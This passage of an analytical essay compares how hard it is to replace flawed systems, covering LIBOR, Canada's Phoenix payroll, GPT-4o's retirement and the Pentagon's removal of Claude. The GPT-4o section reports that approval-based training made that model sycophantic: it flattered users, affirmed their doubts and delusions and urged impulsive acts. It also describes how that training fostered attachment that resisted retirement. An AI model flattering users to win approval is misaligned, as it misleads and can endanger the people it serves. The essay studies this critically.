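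This is a strong reply about the repair, but people were able to supervise LIBOR and still did it poorly. Employees at Barclays raised concerns with its compliance department three times, and each time the department failed to deal with them properly. Officials also had a good account of the under-reporting in 2008, yet the exit was slow, mostly because of contracts, habits and the lack of a substitute.

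Understanding what was wrong with LIBOR helped regulators most in choosing its replacement. They could force a change on millions of people with some confidence because they could show that SOFR came from real loans. They would find it much harder to justify a deadline for replacing an AI model if they could not tell whether the new model shared the old one's fault.

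## Canada's Phoenix pay system, which failed after its predecessor was gone

Regulators ended dollar LIBOR only after its replacement had been in use for five years. The Canadian government instead cut many of the staff who ran its old payroll system before it launched the replacement, Phoenix, in 2016. It recognized within months that Phoenix had serious problems, but in late 2026 it still uses the system. Phoenix is conventional payroll software, not AI trained on human approval, but the government lost its fallback much as the hospital could lose the doctors who know how to write letters.

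### Cutting the advisers first

In 2009 the government paid about 290,000 employees with 40-year-old software. The department in charge of pay, now called Public Services and Procurement Canada, considered the software "close to imminent collapse", according to *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative*, a study for the government by the consultancy Goss Gilroy. The software also had to handle more than 80,000 pay rules, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017). About 2,000 pay advisers entered changes such as promotions and parental leave, and corrected mistakes.

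The government decided to buy new software and move the pay work of 46 departments and agencies to a single centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. Between May 2012 and early 2016, it eliminated about 1,200 adviser positions in those departments and replaced them with 460 advisers and 90 support staff in Miramichi. Another 55 departments kept their own advisers, about 800 in total. The plan cost $310 million (all sums here are in Canadian dollars). According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the government expected to save about $70 million a year from 2016–17, mainly by employing fewer advisers.

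Many experienced advisers did not want to move to Miramichi. In October 2014, sixteen months before the launch, more than 700 advisers received notice that they would lose their positions on 1 April 2016. Goss Gilroy found that many soon left for other jobs, so work was already piling up when Phoenix arrived.

Each adviser had previously handled an average of 184 employees' files. The government expected this to rise to 200 in Miramichi and 400 with Phoenix, which would let 460 advisers handle 184,000 files. By July 2015 officials knew that the Miramichi advisers, many of them new to the job, could each handle only about 150. At that rate, 184,000 files would need about 1,230 advisers, roughly the number of positions the government was eliminating. The plan now relied on Phoenix, which had not yet paid any department's employees, to make each adviser more than twice as productive.

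### Budget and schedule as proxies

The project was meant to pay people correctly and on time at a lower cost. The department's plan for 2011–12 listed outcomes to measure, including employee satisfaction and the work required of advisers, but Goss Gilroy found no sign that anyone tracked them. The three executives in charge focused on the budget and the launch date, which were much easier to measure.

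In 2012 IBM, the contractor, said that Phoenix would cost $274 million to build and launch, but the approved budget was $155 million. The executives did not ask for more money. According to the Auditor General, they removed or postponed more than 100 pay functions, assigned fewer people to the project, and cut the gap between its two launch dates from seven months to two.

One of the postponed functions was processing retroactive pay, such as extra pay for someone who had filled in for a manager. More than half of the government's pay transactions concerned events at least 60 days in the past, so advisers would have to handle many of these cases by hand, even though the plan depended on their doing less.

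The executives cut back testing too. The Auditor General checked 111 of the 984 functions planned for the launch and found that 30 were missing. Of the other 81, 20% had failed their tests, and the department had not retested them. The executives also cancelled a pilot in one department in June 2015, because Phoenix still had major defects and rescheduling the pilot would have delayed the launch. According to Goss Gilroy, an internal trial comparing pay runs on the two systems replaced the pilot, but nobody tested Phoenix as a whole before it went live.

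The project nearly succeeded by its proxy measures, schedule and budget. It launched about four months after a date chosen in early 2015 and cost about as much as planned.

### Why the warnings did not stop the launch

In January 2016, departments warned that errors in transferred data could leave hundreds of employees with the wrong pay or none. Fourteen departments and agencies, including some of the largest, reported significant concerns about training, testing and the capacity of the Miramichi centre. On 11 February, Gartner, a consultancy hired by another part of the government, warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. It recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay needs and running the old system in parallel.

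The launch went ahead on 24 February. The Auditor General blamed this largely on a lack of independent oversight. The deputy minister, the department's most senior official, got all his information from the three executives, who told him on 18 February that everything was ready. The department's internal auditors planned four audits of Phoenix but carried out none. An outside firm reviewed the project, but the executives approved its list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project. The firm concluded that Phoenix was ready, despite noting serious concerns about security and the lack of tested contingency plans.

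Some executives also underestimated the advisers' work. Goss Gilroy heard that they had dismissed concerns by describing the project as "replacing a giant calculator".

The job cuts had also made delay difficult. On 29 January officials told deputy ministers from across the government that there was not enough money or staff to keep the old system running during a delay. Cancelling or postponing the cuts would have broken terms agreed with the unions, unless officials at the highest level approved an exception. Even an executive who took every warning seriously would have had to choose between a new system that wasn't ready and an old one that was about to lose more of its staff.

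### The size of the failure

Phoenix paid 120,000 people from February 2016 and another 170,000 from April. The department took four months to recognize that it had a serious problem, and about another year to understand it better. By then, most employees in the departments that relied on Miramichi were waiting for a change or correction to their pay. The Auditor General gave the figures up to 2017, and the later ones come from the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026):

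| Date | Pay requests waiting | Employees affected |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | 41,774 | 15,480 |
| January 2016 | 95,589 | 35,912 |
| April 2016 | 206,223 | 72,182 |
| June 2017 | 494,534 | 152,517 |
| April 2023 | 410,270 | 183,946 |
| September 2025 | 233,653 | 133,619 |

The last two rows include only requests that had missed the processing deadline, while the earlier rows include every waiting request, so the real improvement since 2017 is probably smaller than it looks. The backlog also rose to 447,080 at some point after April 2023, more than seven years after the launch.

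The department's own count of all waiting transactions fell by 412,000, or 65%, between its peak in January 2018 and 25 March 2026, according to its briefing for parliament's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026). That implies a peak of about 630,000, with about 220,000 still waiting.

In September 2025, 66% of the requests in the backlog were more than a year old and 7% were more than six years old. Errors also remained common in new pay. In 2024–25, 29% of employees had a mistake in their basic pay or in their pay for filling in for a superior.

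The failure quickly used up the promised savings. In 2017 the Auditor General reported that departments expected to spend $540 million over three years on fixing pay problems, and warned that this would not be enough. The Standing Senate Committee on National Finance later put the unplanned spending at about $2.2 billion. Alex Benay, then a senior official at the department, put the total at about $5.1 billion by June 2025 (The Canadian Press, 2025), which equals 73 years of the promised savings.

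It is not clear how much of the $5.1 billion the government would have spent on pay anyway. The Government of Canada's *Phoenix pay system expenditures, 2024–25* includes $57 million for some departments' regular pay work. But it also lists $146.1 million for additional work that Phoenix caused in departments, and that amount alone is about twice the annual savings. Future totals may be harder to find. In *Don't hide the cost of Phoenix*, the Public Service Alliance of Canada, a union, objected to an official recommendation to stop publishing the costs.

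### Why the government could not go back

Systems usually become entrenched over time, but Phoenix was hard to leave from its first day because the government had already dismantled the alternative. The department finished its contingency plan less than two weeks before the launch and never tested it. In all but one of the plan's scenarios, Phoenix would keep running while staff solved the problem. In its *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay*, the department now accepts that there was "no viable path to revert".

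The old system needed people who knew the pay rules, and many of them had left. The government could hire replacements, but Goss Gilroy heard that a new adviser can take several years to master the work. By mid-2017 departments had hired, reassigned or planned to add almost 1,400 people, more than the 1,200 positions eliminated, yet the backlog was still growing. The government had paid to restore the number of staff without restoring their experience. (Advisers who stayed could also have lost skills through lack of practice, which is a separate problem.)

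Experienced advisers alone would not have been enough. The 55 departments that kept their advisers also had to use Phoenix, and the two that the Auditor General examined had significant difficulties too. Statistics Canada, which had people who could use its existing pay system, avoided some of the trouble by keeping that system for the temporary workers it hired for the 2016 census.

This mechanism could affect any project that pays for itself by cutting staff. The government saves little while the old advisers remain, so a manager who has promised savings in the first year has a reason to remove them before anyone knows whether the new system works. If it then fails, people may notice at once but still need years to correct it. A missing paycheque is very hard to overlook, so ignorance of the failure explains only a small part of why Phoenix has lasted ten years.

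### The replacement

The government plans to move 100 departments and agencies to a new system called Dayforce. Its preliminary estimate of the cost is more than $4.2 billion, over 13 times the cost of the original project, although Dayforce will also replace 30 separate personnel systems. According to the Auditor General, the estimate leaves out what departments will spend on the move. More detailed estimates are due in December 2026.

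The first three departments should move in 2027. In January 2026 the department brought the date for the last ones forward from 2034 to 31 March 2031, fifteen years after Phoenix began. It has some reason to hurry because Phoenix's supplier could stop supporting the software as early as 2036.

Officials have known since 2016 that they should simplify the pay rules before changing systems, but by September 2025 they had agreed on few changes with the unions. The department has therefore ordered three custom additions to Dayforce, at a cost of almost $4 million a year, to handle the existing rules.

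The backlog also makes Phoenix harder to leave, because old errors could carry over into Dayforce if staff don't clear them first. The government concentrated on two of the departments that will move first and cut their backlogs by 61% and 44% in six months, compared with 21% elsewhere. Job cuts could slow this progress. In *Leadership change at critical moment for Phoenix pay system*, a second union, PIPSC, warned in March 2026 that the cuts would bring a surge of complicated pay requests, just as the executive leading the replacement was stepping down.

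### Whether parallel running would have prevented it

Phoenix could simply be a case of bad management. The Auditor General called it an "incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight". The executives skipped parallel running, an ordinary precaution in which an organization uses the old and new systems on the same cases for a time and compares the results.

Suppose an employee fills in for her manager for six weeks in the autumn, and her department submits the paperwork in December. Under the old system she gets $900 in back pay, while under Phoenix she gets nothing until an adviser calculates the amount by hand. Running both systems in parallel would reveal the difference before payday, and she would receive the $900. If thousands of such differences appeared, the government could postpone the switch to Phoenix and keep paying everyone.

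This would probably have exposed many of Phoenix's faults, and the cost looks small in hindsight. If another year of the old arrangements had cost only the $70 million in lost savings and prevented the whole $5.1 billion loss, it would have been worth paying for if the chance of failure was above 1.4%. If it had cost three times as much and prevented only half the loss, the threshold would still have been about 8%.

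Officials in 2016 did not know the eventual cost, but they had a precedent. In 2010 the health department of Queensland, Australia, launched a payroll system for 78,000 employees that soon made serious errors. Within four months the department had clear leadership and a full recovery plan, which the Auditor General contrasted with Canada's slow response. The recovery still cost more than $1.2 billion, or over $15,000 per employee, and was not quite complete eight years later, so good management after a launch seems to be a poor substitute for having a system to fall back on.

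The criticism of the managers is therefore right, but the mechanism can still do harm. By the time Gartner recommended parallel running, the government had already arranged to lose the people needed for it. Parallel running also costs the most just when managers expect to save money, so they have a reason to skip it unless a law or a superior requires an exit plan.

The government has learned part of this lesson. It plans to compare Dayforce's results with existing pay over several pay periods, move departments in four waves, and keep a way to return to the old systems. Benay defended the extra cost of running Phoenix and Dayforce side by side, saying this was better than moving everyone at once. But the department shortened the changeover by three years, partly to reduce that cost, and the Auditor General warned that the shorter schedule could leave less time for testing and correction.

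Parallel running would be harder with approval-trained AI. Pay rules give a correct amount for each employee, so a difference between two payroll systems shows that at least one is wrong. If the hospital's doctors and its model each wrote a letter for the same patient, the letters would almost always differ, and someone would have to judge which was better. Patients asked to choose could prefer a reassuring letter that leaves out a warning. The hospital would need experienced doctors to check the letters against patients' records and later health. Employing those doctors would also preserve its fallback, but it would reduce the savings that made the model attractive.

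## GPT-4o, a flawed model that its users wanted to keep

Public servants who went unpaid had no reason to defend Phoenix, but many GPT-4o users fought to keep the model despite its recognized fault. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' approval. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), the company released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default for 451 days. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed a bad update to the model within days. Withdrawing the whole model from ChatGPT took two attempts, in August 2025 and February 2026, and as of December 2026 software developers can still use some versions.

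### How an update came to flatter users

OpenAI builds each major update by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. The April 2025 update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations, and recent data. OpenAI wrote on 2 May that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

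The feedback came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and OpenAI used it as an additional reward signal in training. The signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour responses that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

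Some made-up scores show how much a change in weighting can matter. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs data score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If thumbs data make up 20% of the reward, the honest answer leads by 0.4 points. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula for ideal training, with β = 10, a model that began by flattering half the time would end up flattering in 2% of answers in the first case and 88% in the second.

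Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* describes a user who asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to that than they realized.

### Why the tests did not stop it

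Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation. It also ran A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their ratings and usage with other users'. The results of both looked good. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, and the A/B tests measured much the same approval that the new reward signal had trained the model to get.

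Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and OpenAI had not told them to look for sycophancy. Forced to choose, OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers over a few people's impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

A New York Times investigation emphasized commercial motives more. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but managers overruled it when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. Daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success, according to a summary by the technology site The Decoder.

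On this account, OpenAI chose models partly by how much people wanted to return to them. Some users were already strongly attached before the April update. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's reprint of the investigation, reports that in March Altman and other leaders received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had.

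### A quick rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The fault was clear by Sunday, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began returning users to the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

This correction was unusually easy because the previous version still worked, one company controlled both versions, and users had only had a few days to get used to the new one. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics looked good.

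The rollback restored an earlier version that was still sycophantic, according to The Decoder. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the whole industry had the problem and that fully solving it would take substantial changes to how developers train their models.

### Removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT without notice. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reports that about a day later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. It also reports that by 12 August all paying users had the model again by default, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

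Altman also admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on for their work was a mistake. He wrote that people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier technologies, and that OpenAI had been tracking this attachment for about a year, according to Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025).

In September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the restored service could now move sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. In October, questions about GPT-4o dominated a public Q&A with Altman. He said that some users loved the model and that it was harming others, and promised to keep it available to paying adults.

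On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered much of what those users wanted. The company made no change at that point to the API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. Access has since ended in stages:

| Date | What happened to GPT-4o |
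|---|---|
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retired it from ordinary use in ChatGPT |
| 17 February 2026 | The API lost "chatgpt-4o-latest", the version kept in step with ChatGPT |
| 3 April 2026 | Business and education customers lost it in their custom assistants |
| 23 October 2026 | The original version of May 2024 reached its API shutdown date |
| 14 January 2027 | The last two dated text versions are due to leave the API |

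OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives the April date, and its *Deprecations* gives the February and October API dates. OpenAI announced the final shutdown on 14 October 2026. That gave developers three months to move, although OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less.

Developers will therefore have had some form of GPT-4o for eleven months longer than most paying ChatGPT users, and about seventeen months longer than free users, who lost it in August 2025. But the remaining versions date from August and November 2024. Wu notes that OpenAI never offered a permanent copy of the later version ChatGPT users knew, so even someone willing to use the API could not get that version back.

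### What users said they would lose

The first detailed study of the protests, from Syracuse University, was *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). It covers 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts that 381 accounts published on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten categories it fitted.

About 27% of the posts expressed relational attachment, such as treating the model as a friend, and 13% expressed instrumental dependency, such as building work around it. These figures include the 6% that expressed both. Another 59% of all posts fitted none of the ten categories. The split between attachment and dependency is rough, because the paper's definitions put "parasocial bonding", a one-sided emotional tie found in 325 posts, under instrumental dependency, even though the paper reports only 192 posts in that whole group.

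The percentages come from posts by people who joined a protest, so they don't measure how common attachment was among ChatGPT's users. The ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts. People writing for an audience may also exaggerate their grief or anger.

Losing the choice of model seems to have angered people separately from losing a companion. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not significantly more likely to use the language of grief and friendship. OpenAI might therefore have faced less protest if it had given notice, even if the replacement had been the same.

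Wu's larger study covered 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, sorted the posts into categories Wu had defined. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. A post could count towards two categories.

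Only 2.3% of the posts with enough content to classify were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Lai suggests that many users saw their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o, so moving to another company's model would not have preserved it, and protesting was the only option that could bring it back.

### The users' case

Some users had strong reasons to object. One person in Lai's sample used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and lost it without warning. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Some autistic users relied on it to sort out their feelings and put them into words, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. In *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025), a Japanese user describes crying all morning after losing a model that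 had felt like a friend.

The paper *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests interpreting the protests as grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost capability. That may describe many of the posts, but it does not account for the person whose business suffered. Grief is also a real harm, even if the attachment that caused it was unwise. Someone who relies on a model for comfort may be worse off when it suddenly disappears, and may need time and other support to replace it.

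Campaigners also dispute the 0.1% figure. ChatGPT had switched people to GPT-5 automatically, and free users could not choose GPT-4o. If 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would equal 2% of those able to choose the model. With hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT, even 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people a day. By 11 October 2026, a petition to keep GPT-4o had 23,930 signatures.

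These arguments support giving users notice, help switching models and perhaps a longer transition, but they are less persuasive as reasons to keep the model indefinitely. People can accurately report that a model comforted them and still be unable to tell whether it also encouraged a false belief, since a sycophantic answer can feel like good advice.

### Reported harms and lawsuits

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The Human Line Project, a support group, had gathered about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots by February 2026, most of them involving GPT-4o, according to The Decoder.

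Such counts show that crises occurred while people were using the model, but not how many it caused. Some people may have turned to ChatGPT because they were already unwell, and among hundreds of millions of users, some would have had a crisis anyway. GPT-4o was the default for over a year, so it would appear in many cases even if it were no more dangerous than other models. The argument that it made some crises worse relies more on conversations in which it affirmed delusions.

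In February 2026, a California judge combined 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and a killing. The plaintiffs' lawyers allege that the company put engagement ahead of safety. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that families in the San Francisco proceedings were still finding out whether the company could be held legally responsible.

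Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI falsely described its products as safe. They also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. These suits concern OpenAI's products in general, so a ruling against the company would not necessarily be a finding about GPT-4o.

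### How approval becomes a switching cost

LIBOR's switching costs came mainly from contracts and Phoenix's from the loss of experienced staff, rather than from the faults themselves. With GPT-4o, the same training could produce both the fault and the resistance to correcting it. OpenAI showed users pairs of answers and trained updates on the ones they preferred. This training favours answers that make people feel understood, whether or not the answers are good for them. People who feel understood come back, share more about themselves, and build habits around the model. When the company tries to remove it, they protest or cancel their subscriptions.

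Suppose 400,000 subscribers who each pay $240 a year are attached to a model, and a quarter of them would cancel if the company removed it. Removing it would cost the company $24 million a year in revenue. If the model does $100 million of harm a year, but the company expects to pay only $10 million of that in legal costs while users and their families bear the rest, the company has a financial reason to keep the model.

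Now suppose that only 40,000 attached subscribers remain six months later, so removing the model would cost $2.4 million a year. The company would now gain by removing it, even if expected legal costs had halved to $5 million. The company's earlier decision depended on how many people were attached, and the model influenced that decision only by answering their questions.

VentureBeat reports a stronger claim from a critic named Terre, who saw the campaign to save GPT-4o as evidence that the model was unsafe. He argued that it had become so good at catering to people's preferences that they resisted its retirement. But people would also defend a model that had really helped them. The protests show that GPT-4o was hard to remove. Judging whether it should have been removed requires other evidence, such as users' conversations with it.

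Users can also become attached to models that aren't especially sycophantic. In August 2025 about 200 people held a mock funeral in San Francisco for Anthropic's Claude 3 models, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Lai cites similar grief among users of Replika, a companion app, after its maker removed erotic role-play in 2023. Approval training probably strengthens attachment by making a model more pleasing, but nobody has measured how much of the attachment to GPT-4o it caused.

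Switching models can be much harder for some users than for others. Several people, including some in romantic relationships with their chatbots, told the journalist Joanna Stern that GPT-5 felt much the same because ChatGPT's memory had preserved their jokes and favourite phrases. Letting people carry such a history to a new model could make it easier to withdraw the old one, but it might also carry over their dependence.

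### A late correction or a successful one

On one reading, commercial pressure delayed the correction of a known problem by six months. Shortly before GPT-5's launch, OpenAI had written that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It removed the model, then restored it for paying users. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain. The people who asked for it back were probably among the most attached to it, and so perhaps among those most at risk.

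But the August removal may not have been meant as a safety correction. OpenAI removed eight models at once, partly to spare users a confusing menu. The later safety measures also reduced the danger without removing the model, at least if the system moved the right conversations. Free users never got GPT-4o back, so for most people the August removal was permanent.

OpenAI's account supports a more favourable reading, in which the correction succeeded once a good substitute existed. The company says users told it in August that they needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It used their feedback to change the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. By January, nearly everyone was using other models.

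The low usage is weaker support for this than it seems, because OpenAI had made its newer models the default and limited GPT-4o to paying users. Many people may have switched because it was easiest. In Wu's study, the lack of an equivalent alternative was still a common complaint. The substitute was good enough for OpenAI to retire GPT-4o with consequences it could accept, but that is a lower standard than satisfying the people who wanted to keep it.

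Both readings can be partly right. OpenAI most plausibly brought GPT-4o back in August to avoid losing paying customers, and the second removal was easier because fewer people were using the model. Regulators ended LIBOR in a similar way, by stopping new contracts while old ones expired. OpenAI could move much faster because it owned the model and needed nobody's consent. If GPT-4o had belonged to many companies, or if a large share of users had still chosen it every day, the same attachment could have delayed its removal longer.

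The retirement tested only a change from one OpenAI model to another. OpenAI said that GPT-5 was less sycophantic, but it made later versions warmer in response to the users who had wanted GPT-4o back. If those changes also restored some of the flattery, retiring GPT-4o did not fully remove the fault. Replacing it with a system that did not seek users' approval at all might have met far more resistance.

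### Keeping the model without keeping the service

In July 2026, an alliance led by an Austrian digital rights group called on OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run the model, or at least to promise not to delete them. The alliance pointed out that OpenAI itself had rated the model as low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. According to 量子位, OpenAI had not responded by October.

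Publishing GPT-4o's weights would let users keep their companion and spare OpenAI the cost of running it. But those ratings did not measure emotional dependence. If the model proved more harmful than people now believe, nobody could recall the copies. OpenAI could also no longer move a conversation about suicide to a safer model.

Anthropic promised in November 2025 that, for as long as the company exists, it would preserve the weights of every model it had released. It also kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026. If OpenAI preserved GPT-4o's weights privately, it could let researchers study the model or give former users supervised access, and still end that access later.

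## The Pentagon's removal of Claude and other supplier changes in 2026

OpenAI owned GPT-4o and could retire it without anyone's consent. The US Department of Defense had a harder task in 2026, when it set out to remove Claude, a model it did not own and that contractors and staff had built into military work. The removal took about seven months, longer than the department had ordered but shorter than one contractor had predicted.

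The Pentagon removed Claude over a dispute about how the military could use it, not to correct a proxy failure. Anthropic, which makes Claude, wanted contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on using the model for any lawful purpose. Many of the people who used Claude thought it was better than its rivals. The case can therefore help measure switching costs, but not whether an institution would notice a proxy failure or agree to end one.

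### How Claude became part of military work

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to get its model approved for the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. It received a $200 million defence contract in July 2025. Palantir, a defence software company, hosted Claude inside the secure networks, where the model turned large amounts of raw information into readable intelligence but had no connection to weapons. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told the magazine that the military used Claude more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an independent agent.

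Claude also worked inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyses intelligence and helps choose targets. Reuters reported in March 2026 that Maven relied on many prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Military staff had also built their own workflows, along with AI agents that searched large amounts of data.

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was simple to remove one model and install another. What people had built around the model was harder to move. Suppose a workflow uses Claude to read 500 reports, list every place and date in a fixed format, and pass the list to a mapping program. If the new model writes dates differently, the mapping program may leave some events off the map, and someone has to notice the gaps and rewrite the instructions.

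A replacement also had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified network. Lauren Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

Users had also learned which of Claude's answers to double-check. Suppose Claude and its replacement each make 10 mistakes in 100 summaries. Claude gets 8 dates and 2 names wrong, while the replacement gets 2 dates and 8 names wrong. An analyst who has learned to check only dates would miss 2 of Claude's mistakes but 8 of the replacement's, even though the two models are equally accurate. Lauren Kahn expected a problem of this kind early in the transition, but it should shrink as users learn which mistakes the new model tends to make.

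### What people expected in March

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the ban on 27 February 2026 and allowed six months to switch providers, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). In early March, the department formally told Anthropic it was a "supply chain risk", which could also force other government contractors to stop using Claude, Fortune (2026) reported.

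The department had only a partial fallback at that point. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reported that Elon Musk's xAI had recently agreed to let the military use its model, Grok, in classified systems, but that Grok was unlikely to match Claude. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were available only in unclassified systems. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Hegseth announcing the ban, but any replacement for Claude still had to pass security reviews.

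Early estimates suggested that the change would be slow. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Counted from Hegseth's order, that period would have ended between February and August 2027.

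Some staff added to the delay. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping the government and Anthropic would reach a deal before the deadline.

Waiting for a deal could be sensible for an individual office. Suppose moving a workflow costs $50,000 and its owner sees a 40% chance of a settlement before the deadline. Waiting then cuts the expected cost to $30,000, provided the office can still finish in time. LIBOR's users similarly put off leaving until they believed the rate would end.

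Other people moved early because they had more to lose by waiting. One official said that staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Within days of the ban, an investor in defence start-ups said that ten of its companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. These companies followed the order strictly because they had large defence contracts. On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel said that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven, as Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*. This statement of policy does not show that the Corps had already moved any work to another model.

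The change also immediately disrupted work. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Developers lost Claude Code, which many had used to write software.

### How long the removal took

On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the move was complete and that the rest should follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him saying that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago".

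The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The department had planned to finish by the end of August but ran late because Claude was in several systems, according to a Korean account of the BBC's story (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). Judging by the date of the BBC's report, the department finished up to five weeks late.

The date of Maven's move is less clear. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported on 8 June that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across classified systems. The BBC's story, published in Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), says the department used Claude through Maven and has "now" had to move to other models.

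Both reports are consistent with Michael's statement if Maven moved by early summer and other systems caused the delay. But Michael gave no date, and he had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had a reason to make the change sound easy. If Maven moved in August or September, the most deeply embedded system took most of the time allowed. Either way, the department had finished by early October.

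The removal therefore took a little over half as long as Saunders's shorter estimate for certification. He was estimating the time to replace a whole system, whereas Maven stayed in place with a different model, which may have required less checking. Rival suppliers were also eager for the work, and Hegseth had made the change a priority. The department approves software for its own networks, so its leaders may have been able to speed up the reviews. Public accounts do not show how much each factor helped.

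Anthropic's legal challenge to the designation could have stopped the removal, but a federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). By then most of the work had moved to new suppliers, so a ruling for Anthropic would have left the department to choose between keeping them and paying to switch back.

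Michael's 90% figure covers only how much work had moved. On the replacements' quality, he said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. In March, a contractor had told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both accounts could be right, since the suppliers had released new models in the meantime, but neither Michael nor the contractor offered measurements.

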